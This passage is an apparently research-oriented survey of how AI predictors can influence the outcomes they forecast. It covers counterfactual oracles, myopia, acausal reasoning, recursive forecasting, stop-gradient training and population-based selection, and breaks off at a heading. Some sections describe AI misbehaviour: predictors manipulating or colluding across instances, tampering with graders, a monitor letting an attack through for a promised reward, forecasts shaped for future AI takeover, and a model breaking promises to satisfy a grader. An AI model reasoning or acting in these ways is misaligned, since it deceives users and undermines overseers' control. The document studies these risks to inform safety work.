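Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider how to get such forecasts from language models. They treat a language model as a predictor of the text that its developers' data collection would pick up. A prompt then works like an observation. The model infers what kind of world would have produced the prompt's text and predicts what other text would appear in that world. One could get a forecast that nobody has influenced by writing a prompt from a world in which people ignore the model's predictions.

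People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model given a prompt in which they did may conclude that something stranger is going on, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI, and predict what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues think a random draw would work better. People commit to ignoring the output if a quantum random number generator produces a particular number, and the prompt includes a report that it did. A deceptive AI can't influence a truly random number, but it could fake the report, which is the model's only evidence of the draw.

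Some hypothetical figures show how much this matters. Suppose the model thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a hidden AI exists and would fake the report, and the number comes up by chance 1% of the time. After the report, the probability of the hidden AI is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

Replacing the 1% draw with a coin toss would raise it only to 0.2%, but people who really kept to the commitment would then lose half their answers.

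A rare number could also convince the people in the predicted world that they are living in a simulation, and they might then behave differently. Hubinger and colleagues worry more that other AI systems in that world may predict what the model would have output, and that people may act on those predictions. They conclude that the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI, for example because a solar flare or a nuclear war has set technology back. But a hidden AI could fake news of a disaster too. If the disaster is less likely than the hidden AI, the model will assign a higher probability to the news being fake than to it being true.

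Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking the model only about the period between the end of its training data and its construction. The model's forecasts can't cause anything that happened then. But the model has information that it was eventually built, so its forecasts may favour histories that lead to its construction, and similar models in that period may produce forecasts correlated with its own. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about prompts that describe people ignoring the model, and somewhat more hopeful about prompts that describe a world without AI predictors.

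### Counterfactual objectives and counterfactual beliefs

Rubi and Johannes distinguish oracles with counterfactual objectives from oracles with counterfactual beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design gives the oracle a counterfactual objective. The oracle may know that people read 99% of its answers, but it gets no reward for those. An oracle with counterfactual beliefs tries to forecast the real world but doesn't know that anyone will see the forecast.

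An oracle with a counterfactual objective can still steer the real world. Rubi and Johannes compare it to someone asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer that impresses their friends. The oracle's reward likewise neither encourages nor discourages influencing its readers. If training has also given the oracle some other goal, it can pursue that goal by choosing between answers that score equally well, or by changing digits that barely affect the score. The grading would do little to correct this behaviour because it doesn't penalise what happens after people read an answer.

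In the comments on Wei Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects that the grader computing the loss is a physical system, so the oracle may find a way to interfere with it. An oracle whose goal is a low recorded loss could tamper with the grader, while one whose goal is a forecast that matches the outcome could try to change the outcome, if it can get out of confinement. Wei Dai concludes that developers need an oracle that minimises its loss as if it had no influence on the outcome, even if it does. He calls this a rather unnatural kind of agent and doubts that training would easily produce it.

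Rubi and Johannes prefer counterfactual beliefs, because an oracle that doesn't know it can affect the world has no reason to try. But such beliefs are harder to create. Developers would have to find and remove the oracle's knowledge of itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could not infer its own existence. It might be able to infer this just from learning that machines can make predictions.

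Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), plans using a model in which nobody reads its answer. The false assumption is confined to that model, so no answer has to be withheld from people in the real world.

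## Short-sighted predictors and chains of forecasts

A myopic predictor optimises only the score of its current forecast. A predictor that isn't myopic may misreport today to get better scores later. Rubi and Johannes note that a predictor that maximises its total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error would benefit if people stopped asking. A counterfactual oracle could have the same incentives, because the answers that people do read affect what they ask next.

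Myopia removes these motives, but it doesn't stop a predictor from using a forecast to influence the outcome it predicts. Suppose one system makes both forecasts in the bank run example, p on Monday and q on Tuesday, about a run on Friday. Tuesday's instance doesn't see Monday's forecast, and the risk is again 0.2 + 0.2p + 0.2q. A myopic predictor that follows CDT counts only each forecast's effect on its own score, so it reports 0.25 on both days when the true risk is 30%. A predictor that minimises its total loss also counts the effect of Monday's forecast on Tuesday's score, so it reports 0 on both days when the true risk is 20%. Myopia therefore reduces the error from 20 percentage points to 5.

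Rubi and Johannes think the remaining influence may be fairly harmless. A prophecy fulfils itself only if people go along with it, and people usually won't do something they expect to end badly. Rubi and Johannes mention a predicted fall in share prices as an exception, since selling makes sense for anyone who expects the fall. A bank run is an exception for the same reason.

### One forecast or a short period

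A predictor that is myopic per forecast optimizes the accuracy of a single forecast, while a time-limited predictor optimizes its score over a short period, such as the next week, across every forecast that affects that score. The per-forecast predictor's objective can still depend on events in 2050 if its question resolves then. It may even try to make an old forecast come true if its objective rewards that forecast's accuracy in hindsight.

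Rubi and Johannes are not optimistic that time limits will make predictions safe. If a predictor is scored partly on how its unresolved forecasts currently look, it can manipulate them immediately, however short the period. If only resolved forecasts count, it may have no time to manipulate anything, but it also has no reason to be accurate about questions that resolve later.

*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode in training as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one. An episode need not match a single conversation. If developers give one reward for a month of forecasts, a model that optimises only for the current episode can still make one of those forecasts worse to improve another.

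### How acausal reasoning undoes myopia

Suppose that shading a forecast (moving it slightly away from the truth) lowers its own score by 0.01 and raises the score of another forecast in the series by 0.05. A myopic predictor that follows CDT expects to lose 0.01 by shading, so it stays honest. A myopic predictor that treats its choice as evidence about the other instances expects a net gain of 0.04 from shading, even though it still optimizes only its own score. If it shades, the other instances probably shade too, and one of them raises this predictor's score by 0.05.

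Rubi and Johannes think this kind of cooperation is especially likely if the predictor expects more questions before the current one resolves. In the two-day bank run, a myopic predictor that expects its two forecasts to match reports 0 on both days, as a non-myopic predictor does.

The gain of 0.04 assumes that the other instance certainly makes the same choice. Let d be the amount by which shading raises the probability that the helpful instance also shades. The expected gain is then

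0.05d − 0.01,

which is positive if d is above 0.2. A fairly weak correlation is therefore enough. Instances with the same weights may well be that similar, but different questions or further training between forecasts could make them less so.

If the helpful instance came earlier and the predictor already knows whether that instance shaded its forecast, the predictor's own choice provides no further evidence about it. EDT then recommends honesty, for the same reason it recommends two-boxing when both boxes are transparent, but an FDT predictor may still shade.

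*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) makes the same argument with a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 points in the next. A myopic agent should press it, but the agent may expect its predecessor to have made the same choice. In that case it expects a total of 1 − 10 = −9 points if it presses and 0 if it refrains, so it refrains. Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press the button, because a deceptive system would also get through training by giving up reward now for more reward later.

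Uncertainty about one's place in the series can have a similar effect. Suppose the 10 points come off the reward of every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step expects to lose more from pressing than the 1 point it gains. Xu and Hubinger also describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the two players' actions have a 50% chance of being swapped. Each player then expects the average of the two payoffs, so cooperating is better even for a selfish player who treats the other's choice as fixed. With the shading figures, a predictor gains from shading if it has more than a one-in-six chance of receiving the other forecast's score.

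Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which agents would always defect against their copies, break acausal deals, never doubt who they are and never turn themselves into a different kind of agent. CDT fails the last condition, because a CDT agent can expect to do better by becoming an agent that keeps acausal deals. A commenter points out that never doubting who you are is not enough, since an agent could be sure that it is in a simulation. LCDT was a later attempt at a decision theory for myopia.

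### Predicting the next prediction

Time-limited myopia also makes long-term forecasts hard to get. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal that Redwood Research published in April 2026, describes a hypothetical model called Requiem whose one-month forecasts are excellent. Its three-month forecasts look even more polished but are poor. During training, developers could check only forecasts that resolved within about a month, and they had a reward model grade the longer ones immediately. Requiem therefore learned to make its long-term forecasts look convincing.

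Arun's solution is to replace one long forecast with a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November, it works as follows:

1. On 7 August, the developers ask the model what it will predict on 7 September about its own 7 October forecast.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October, and reward the August answer for how closely it matches the new one.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win, and reward the September answer in the same way.
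4. On 7 November, they reward the October forecast for its accuracy about the actual result.

Each answer earns its reward within about a month, so a model that optimizes only for near-term reward still has an incentive to predict well. In 2023, Rubi and Johannes had briefly mentioned chaining single-step predictions. A commenter on *Higher-order forecasts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggested a similar approach for human forecasters, who have little incentive to work on questions about 2050.

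The argument for honesty works backwards from the election. Let X be 1 if a given candidate wins and 0 otherwise, and let I be what the model knows at each date. Under the Brier score, the best October forecast is

p(Oct) = E[X | I(Oct)].

If the September reward depends on the squared gap to the October forecast, the best September answer is the expected October forecast:

p(Sept) = E[p(Oct) | I(Sept)] = E[X | I(Sept)].

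The second equality holds because a forecaster's current estimate is the average of its possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose that, by the model's estimate, an upcoming poll is equally likely to lead to an October forecast of 80% or 40%. Its best September answer is 60%, which is also its current probability that the candidate will win. The same reasoning applies to August.

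Arun argues that if the model could foresee a mistake in its next forecast, its future self would have an incentive to avoid it, so the best strategy is to forecast the real outcome. This assumes that the future self is at least as good at finding the mistake. The final comparison with reality is essential, because otherwise every instance could answer 50% and get a perfect score.

### The parallel with temporal-difference learning

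Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of reinforcement learning methods that improve an early estimate by comparing it with a later one. The update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here s is the current state and s′ the next one, V is the estimated value of a state, r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on future rewards, and α is the learning rate. In the first step of the election example, s is 7 August, s′ is 7 September, and V is the model's forecast on each date. There is no intermediate result, so r = 0, and no discounting, so γ = 1. The rule becomes

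V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)].

If the August forecast was 60%, the September forecast is 70% and α is 0.1, the update moves the August estimate to 61%.

TD learning makes a system better at estimating values, whereas Arun mainly aims to get a model to use a forecasting ability it already has. The method might therefore work before any training if the model understands the rewards and believes they are real. Arun thinks credibility could be a serious problem for careless developers, because a model that suspects it is being tested may give whatever answer would look good immediately. The method might still work almost as well if the model believes the developers reward only some of its answers.

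A shared bias can accumulate along the chain. Suppose a preference for optimistic answers leads each instance to add 2 percentage points to its best estimate, and each estimate accounts for the same bias in later forecasts. October's forecast is then 2 points too high, September's is 4 and August's is 6. Arun notes that such a bias grows linearly under the Brier score but exponentially under the logarithmic score. By contrast, a lack of skill at forecasting elections directly affects only the last forecast. Training on the gap at each step should reduce the bias over time.

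### Self-fulfilling forecasts and collusion

A chain of forecasts doesn't correct the last forecast if that forecast influences its own outcome. In the bank run, suppose depositors read only the last forecast, p, so the risk is 0.2 + 0.4p. A myopic predictor that takes this effect into account reports 0. Earlier instances of the predictor correctly predict that report and get perfect scores, even though the true risk is 20%.

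If people read the earlier forecasts too, each instance has an incentive to make the next forecast easier to predict. Arun describes several AI companies asking a shared system whether their competitors will keep deploying new models cautiously over the next six months. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides that it can't risk slowing down alone, and the forecast comes true. Arun mentions LCDT and forecasts about worlds without such predictors as possible remedies, but says both would need changes to work here. The problem gets harder if the model also acts in the world between forecasts.

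Arun is unsure how serious collusion between instances would be, since it seems hard to shape the world by answering one question repeatedly. But the instances can also collude without affecting the world. Suppose that in August the election is a toss-up, and by September the model knows for certain who will win. These are the forecasts for the winner and the resulting squared errors:

| | August | September | October | Total loss |
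|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.250 |
| Gradual forecasts | 50% | 67% | 83% | 0.083 |

Squared errors penalise one large jump more than several small ones, so the instances get a lower total penalty if they release the news gradually. A myopic predictor that follows CDT has no reason to do this. In September it expects an honest October forecast of 100%, so it answers 100%. But a predictor that chooses one rule for all its instances, without knowing which position it will occupy, would prefer gradual forecasts, and people would learn the answer too late.

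Arun also warns against training another system to get favourable forecasts from the chain, because that system could learn to tamper with the measurements that determine the final reward. Even without such training, the forecaster has an incentive to predict the measurement rather than what people care about. If developers ask which method of detecting misaligned AI works best, and grade the answer on test models they built themselves, the forecaster will likely recommend whatever works on those models, even though that method might miss real misalignment.

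### Losing control of the reward

The chain also requires developers to control the reward until the question resolves. Suppose the developers ask whether AI systems will take over. If the model expects those systems to control the final reward, its last instance has a reason to give whatever answer the systems would reward. Earlier instances then have a reason to predict that answer, even if none of them cares about anything more than a month away. The chain that makes a short-sighted model useful for long-term questions therefore also lets a distant rewarder influence its present forecasts.

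Arun recommends using the method mainly for events that resolve well before any takeover. Developers could ask about early warning signs, such as safety controls starting to fail. A sign that appears just before the takeover comes too late, because the new rulers could still change the last instance's reward. The gap between the sign and the takeover should be at least as long as the period over which the model cares about reward.

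A model might also shape its forecasts to suit imagined future systems, even when its question resolves long before a takeover. Like the LCDT agent with a thousand simulated copies, it could assign some probability to being in a simulation, and a future AI could be running that simulation. Myopia doesn't prevent this, because the simulator could deliver the reward immediately. Suppose a false forecast loses 0.04 of reward in ordinary training but earns 1 in such a simulation. A model that maximises expected reward should give the false forecast if it puts the probability of being simulated above 0.04/1.04, or about 3.8%. Arun notes that false answers lose reward in real training, so training may remove this reasoning, but the pressure could be too weak.

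Future systems could instead reward a model retroactively, by keeping its records and training it on them after a takeover. This would appeal most to models that care about the distant future. Redwood Research considers a model that monitors another AI and expects a reward for letting an attack through. Developers could delete the monitor's records so that nobody can reward those decisions later, though an attacker might find other ways to reward the monitor.

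The monitor also has to believe that the attacker will pay once the attacker no longer needs help. A CDT agent wouldn't pay just because the monitor's help had depended on that belief, and in theory reinforcement learning favours such agents. But Redwood Research points out that an AI in full control would give up almost nothing by paying, so even a slight regard for its helpers could be enough.

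### Whether models respond to distant rewards

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests that many reward-seeking models will be myopic in calendar time, because training rewarded only the fairly immediate results of their actions. They might still respond to "remote incentives" from people or AI systems that never gain access to the developer's computers. The essay recommends trying to produce models that respond only to the developer's incentives. It calls its analysis speculative.

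Experiments have begun to measure how much models' beliefs about rewards affect their behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

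They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behaviour depended much more on what the documents said the grader rewarded. On 14 coding tests with neutral choices of style, the models also matched the grader's preferences more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests.

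These experiments use the ordinary grader for their task, so the results are only indirect evidence about distant or simulated rewards. A model could respond strongly to its current grader and not at all to a hypothetical future one. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, but the same method could provide one. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which future AI systems reward a certain kind of forecast, train another on documents in which they reward the opposite, and compare the copies' forecasts.

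## Retraining on outcomes that forecasts have changed

If developers keep training a predictor after its release, some of the new data will show how people reacted to its forecasts. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about an imaginary prediction machine, raises the question of whether ordinary training for accuracy produces a predictor that manipulates people so that its forecasts come true. The story grew out of his work on partial agency, where a system optimises in some ways but ignores other ways of reaching the same goal.

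John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggested that the machine might model the world as containing something called the Predict-O-Matic, which seems to make accurate predictions, without recognising it as itself. Such a machine does not plan to influence anyone or search for a fixed point. Its answers will still move towards one if its operators keep asking about the same bank and it learns each time what it answered before and how depositors reacted.

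Whether training rewards manipulation depends on the method. Some methods treat the outcome as given, while others give the predictor credit for changing it.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt defined two standards for this situation in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and Oesterheld and colleagues adapted them to probability forecasts. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after people read the forecast p, and let L(p, f) be the expected loss of reporting p when the probability is f.

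A forecast p is performatively optimal if it gives the lowest value of

L(p, f(p)).

A forecast p* is performatively stable if p = p* gives the lowest value of

L(p, f(p*)).

In the first definition, the forecaster scores each report against the outcome probability that report would produce, while in the second, the forecaster scores every report against f(p*), the probability that p* produces. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best report for a given outcome probability is that probability. A forecast p* is therefore stable exactly when it is a fixed point of f, meaning p* = f(p*).

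In the bank run, when both copies report r, the risk is 0.2 + 0.4r. The stable report is 1/3 and the optimal report under the Brier score is 0. A report of 0 isn't stable because it leads to a risk of 20%, and someone who reported 20% about the same depositors would expect a loss of 0.160 instead of 0.200.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that an agent following CDT could also reach stable forecasts if it believes that the outcome depends on its forecast only acausally. For example, suppose depositors never see the forecast but react to a guess of it by someone who has read the forecaster's code. The forecaster then treats the risk as given, so it can settle only on a report that matches the risk.

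### Where the gradient stops

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes the model a little in the direction that lowers its loss. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes. For the Brier score, the expected loss is

L = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

If f is constant, L changes with p at the rate 2(p − f). If f rises with p at a slope of 0.4, as it does when both copies change together, there is an extra term of 0.4(1 − 2p). Setting p = r and f = 0.2 + 0.4r gives

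1.2r − 0.4 without the extra term, and

0.4r with it.

The first expression is zero at 1/3 and the second is zero at 0. In machine learning software, a stop-gradient keeps a quantity's current value but treats the quantity as a constant when calculating the gradient. Here, a stop-gradient on f removes the extra term.

With a learning rate of 0.5, each update subtracts half the gradient. The stop-gradient update replaces r with 0.2 + 0.4r, while the full update replaces it with 0.8r.

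| Update | Report with a stop-gradient | Report when training through the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.256 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.205 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 0 |
| True risk at the limit | 33% | 20% |

The first update is the same in both columns because a forecaster that reports one half does equally well whichever outcome occurs. A lower learning rate slows both sequences but doesn't change their limits. Developers would also get the first column if they published a report, waited to learn the resulting risk, published that risk as the new report, and repeated this. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation.

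Ordinary supervised training has a stop-gradient built in. The training data record only whether a run happened, as a 1 or a 0, and the software has no formula for how depositors respond to forecasts. Suppose both copies report 0.5, so the true risk is 0.4, and the learning rate is 0.1. If a run happens, the report moves to 0.6, and if not, it moves to 0.4. The average is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48,

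which is exactly where the stop-gradient update would take it. Treutlein and Hudson show that this holds in general: the average update from observed outcomes equals the stop-gradient update.

Treutlein and Hudson also consider Stuart Armstrong's "backwards-facing" oracle, which trains on all past outcomes, not just the latest. If each report in the bank run is the average of all the risks so far, the reports go from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.38 and 0.371. This is slower, but they prove that such an oracle can converge only to a fixed point.

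In the simplest case, ordinary training on outcomes doesn't favour manipulation, even when the forecasts have changed those outcomes. But this result concerns the training signal, not what the model learns. Demski's parable is partly about inner optimisers, systems that arise during training and pursue goals of their own. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that a model can receive the right incentives on every training example and still optimise something else on new questions.

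### Methods that learn from the score alone

Other training methods try different reports, see how each one scores, and make the successful ones more likely, without calculating how the loss changes for a given outcome. Policy gradients, a common technique in reinforcement learning, work this way. So does a system that learns a table of average scores for every possible report and picks the best. In the bank run, the table would show an average loss of 0.222 for a report of 1/3 and 0.200 for a report of 0. The system would choose 0 without representing that depositors read forecasts.

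With two copies, the result depends on whether each copy learns from its own score or from their combined score. Suppose the copies vary their reports independently and each learns only from its own score. When one copy tries a lower number, the other's report doesn't change with it, so training reflects a slope of only 0.2. Both copies settle at 0.25, like the causal oracles. If the developers instead reward each copy for the combined score, training reflects the benefit of lowering both reports, and the copies settle at 0.

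A developer might switch methods for reasons unrelated to influence. The report would then move from 33% to 25% or 0%, even if the scoring rule, the questions and the depositors all stayed the same.

### When retraining settles down

Each round of full retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope of f. In the bank run, that distance shrinks from 0.167 to 0.067 and then 0.027. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues state that repeated retraining converges from any starting point if f always changes by less than some fixed fraction, below 1, of the change in p, and from a nearby starting point if the slope at the fixed point is between −1 and 1.

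A strongly self-defeating forecast can fail this test. In the epidemic example where the probability of many cases is 1 − p, a forecast of 0.8 leads to a true probability of 0.2. Retraining then gives a forecast of 0.2, which leads to a true probability of 0.8, so the forecast alternates between the two values forever. Smaller updates solve this problem. If each update moves the forecast only a quarter of the way to the observed probability, the forecast goes from 0.8 to 0.65, 0.575 and 0.538, and approaches the fixed point at one half. But smaller updates don't help where the slope is above 1, because the observed probability is further from the fixed point than the forecast is, so every update moves the forecast further away.

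Zezulka and Genin discuss a forecast that could make itself false. In their example, which draws on a 1997 study, a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, because doctors had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. If doctors used the forecasts to decide whom to admit, they would treat these patients at home, and more of them would die. If the hospital then retrained the model on those deaths, it would start admitting asthmatic patients again, their risk would fall, and the next model could repeat the original mistake. Zezulka and Genin recommend forecasting how each patient would do under each treatment, which avoids the cycle.

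### How far the best-scoring report is from the truth

When training does go through the outcome, the size of the error depends on the scoring rule. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report p, with higher scores better. Let g be the slope of G, and g′ the rate at which that slope changes. If s is the slope of f, then a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f = s × g / g′.

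The forecaster gains by pushing the outcome towards probabilities with a higher G, and g measures that gain. The penalty for misreporting depends on g′. For the Brier score, g is 2p − 1 and g′ is 2, so the error is s(p − ½).

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of outcomes. The error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the steepness of G, divided by G's smallest curvature in any direction. If the influence is below 1, the distance from the report to the fixed point is at most this bound divided by one minus the influence. The bank run reaches this second bound too, since the report of 0 is 0.2/0.6, or about 33 points, below the fixed point.

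The formula also implies that a suitable rule can make the error as small as one likes for yes-or-no questions. Suppose G is an exponential function, e^(Kp), for some constant K. Its slope is K times G and its curvature is K² times G, so g / g′ is 1/K everywhere and the error is s/K. With s = 0.4 and K = 40, the error is one percentage point. In the bank run, a forecaster that takes both copies into account would report 35%, and the true risk would be 34%. However, the rule is impractical because the penalty for a small mistake is proportional to the curvature, which grows exponentially with p.

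With three or more outcomes, the true probabilities can move in a different direction from the report. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which the forecaster shifts its report along a curve where G is constant, and the true probabilities respond by moving at right angles to that curve, towards higher G. The forecaster thus makes the world more predictable while losing very little score. They prove that every proper scoring rule allows some case of this kind.

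When the influence is weak, the proof shows only that no rule can guarantee an error below about 1.3% of the influence's strength, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point for an influence of 0.1. The best guarantee for the Brier score in the same situation is an error of about 8 percentage points. The theorem leaves open whether some rule could come close to the lower figure, and whether such a rule would have the same impractical penalties as the exponential rule.

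The simulations give a rough idea of typical errors under the Brier score. With two outcomes, the largest error reaches the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. Above that, it falls, because reports can't go below 0 or above 1 and f comes closer to matching the report. With five outcomes, the average error was 0.100, the median was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The average distance to the fixed point was 0.152. These figures are straight-line distances between two lists of five probabilities.

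The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with how strongly the world reacted to the forecast (0.31), so the worst errors tend to occur when the accurate forecast is lopsided. The simulated responses were random and linear, so they may not resemble how people react to real forecasts.

### Comparing forecasts on the same outcomes

Regret is a forecaster's total loss minus the loss of the best available rival. Its value here depends on which outcomes are used to score the rival. Treutlein and Hudson score both forecasters on the outcomes that followed the actual forecast. In the bank run, a forecaster that reports 0 then has an expected regret of 0.040 per forecast, because a rival could report the true risk of 20%. A forecaster that reports 1/3 has no regret. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under some technical conditions, average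 regret falls to zero exactly when average error does.

Other researchers let the rival's forecasts change the world too. A rival that reports 0 then faces calmer depositors and has an expected loss of 0.200, so the honest forecaster's regret is 0.022. Minimising this kind of regret leads to the performatively optimal forecast, so two developers could both say they train for low regret and end up with opposite incentives.

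Prediction markets come close to the first kind of comparison. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, the published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, and each trader receives a separate score. A trader with little weight can barely change the outcome, so it can improve its score almost only by being accurate. With ten equally weighted traders in the bank run, the published forecast would be 32.1% and the true risk would be 32.9%. This assumes that each trader treats the others' reports as fixed. Ten copies that recognised their similarity would all report 0, as the acausal oracles do.

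Zero-sum scoring, which rewards one predictor for beating another on the same event, also relies on such a comparison.

### Selection that exposes a hidden incentive

A stop-gradient in training may not be enough if developers also choose between trained systems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this with small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A system causes auto-induced distributional shift when its behaviour changes its own input data. This can be desirable, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learning method wouldn't teach a system to act on it, even with unlimited training.

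In the first test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 raises the system's expected squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25. The system can then predict the first number perfectly on the next step, which lowers the total loss over time if that number's variance is normally above 0.25.

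The second test is the prisoner's dilemma against one's past self described earlier, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1, so an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues wanted short-sighted agents, so an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

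With ordinary training, the systems almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies from the best fifth and randomly adjusts the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. The measure of performance stayed the same and each learner was still short-sighted, but the systems now often failed. They failed more often with larger populations and shorter intervals.

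One explanation is that selection happens over a longer period than each learner's own training, so it can favour learners whose earlier sacrifices raised their later rewards. But the agents also failed when selection took place after every step and was based only on the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was also affected by a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher. EDT would recommend cooperation because of the same correlation, although no agent in the experiment reasoned about it.

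They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that added up rewards over a set number of steps, agents cooperated only if that number was greater than one. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with no selection. These agents chose a random action 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimated value. Because they usually repeated their previous action, most of their cooperation followed cooperation, and most of their defection followed defection. This made cooperation seem more rewarding in the current step than it was.

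In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. The researchers had given each agent an artificial memory of defecting after defection and started the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. The result shows that a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is little evidence of how often the problem would arise elsewhere.

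Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so any sacrifice a learner makes benefits the next learner to arrive. Swapping reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training in both tests and eliminated them in the Q-learning runs. Some cooperation remained when populations were small and selection was frequent, up to 20% of actions with ten learners.

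The last experiment by Krueger and colleagues simulates a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers become more interested in topics they see, and they use the service more or less depending on how much they like its top article. The recommender predicts which article a reader will click on. The researchers compared 20 trials that used population-based training with 20 that didn't.

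Selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but the readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. In most runs, a single type of reader dominated after a few hundred steps. Selection increased these shifts among recommenders with an accuracy above 60% and reduced them among less accurate ones. Context swapping didn't help, perhaps because the copies of the environment grew so different that a recommender suited to one was wrong for another. The researchers built the shifts into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence about the effect of selection, not about how much real readers change.

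A forecaster in the bank run example would face similar pressure. Suppose many forecasters each serve a different town, and developers keep those with the lowest losses. Forecasters that report 0 have an average loss 0.022 lower than those that report 1/3. Individual losses vary so much that each forecaster would need about 1,500 forecasts before this gap was twice its standard error. A company with many users could collect that many forecasts quickly.

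Context swapping wouldn't remove this advantage, because the forecast affects the same outcome that determines its score. Publishing one forecast and grading every candidate on the outcome that follows would be better. If the published forecast is 1/3, a candidate that predicts 1/3 has an expected loss of 0.222, and one that predicts 0 has an expected loss of 0.333.

### Which fixed point training reaches

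When several forecasts would be accurate, treating the outcome as constant doesn't determine which one training will reach. In the newspaper example, f has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. Retraining moves away from 0.6, where the slope is greater than 1, and towards either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it starts. The starting point might depend on whether the historical data came from calm years or a financial crisis.

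Chance can also affect where the forecast ends up when each update uses a single outcome. Suppose the forecast probability of a bank run is 0.58 and each update moves it a tenth of the way towards the outcome. If a run happens, the forecast rises to 0.622, and further training tends to take it to 0.9. If no run happens, it falls to 0.522 and is more likely to approach 0.1.

Training through the outcome determines the answer, but here that answer is worse than either stable fixed point. Reporting 1 gives the lowest expected Brier loss. The newspaper then announces that a run is certain when the true risk is about 95%, and the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 at the fixed points of 0.1 and 0.9.

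Treutlein and Hudson prefer stop-gradients to training through the outcome, but they think a predictor is safest when it forecasts only things it cannot influence. Even with a stop-gradient, the forecast helps produce the outcome that later serves as training data. Training with a stop-gradient therefore lacks consequence-invariance, the property that no training signal depends on the downstream effects of the system's outputs.

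A predictor and its users can also drift towards a fixed point together, even if neither is trying to reach it. Suppose someone regularly asks a predictor what they will do next and tends to follow the answer when it seems practical. Their behaviour becomes more regular, which makes the next forecasts more accurate and so more persuasive.

Accuracy figures would not show that training had reached a bad fixed point. At 0.9, the newspaper's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and further retraining keeps them there. Zezulka and Genin consider false reassurance less insidious than a self-fulfilling warning, because unexpected deaths at least alert the doctors to a mistake.

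Developers could instead try to ensure that there is only one fixed point and that it is safe. A small change can be enough. Suppose 5% of the depositors in the newspaper example never see the forecast and act as if it were 10%, while the rest react as before. The risk at every forecast above 0.1 is then lower than the forecast, so the fixed points at 0.6 and 0.9 disappear, and retraining leads to 0.1 from any starting point. But to find such a change, developers would need to know how depositors react to forecasts they have never seen.

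## Scoring two predictors against each other

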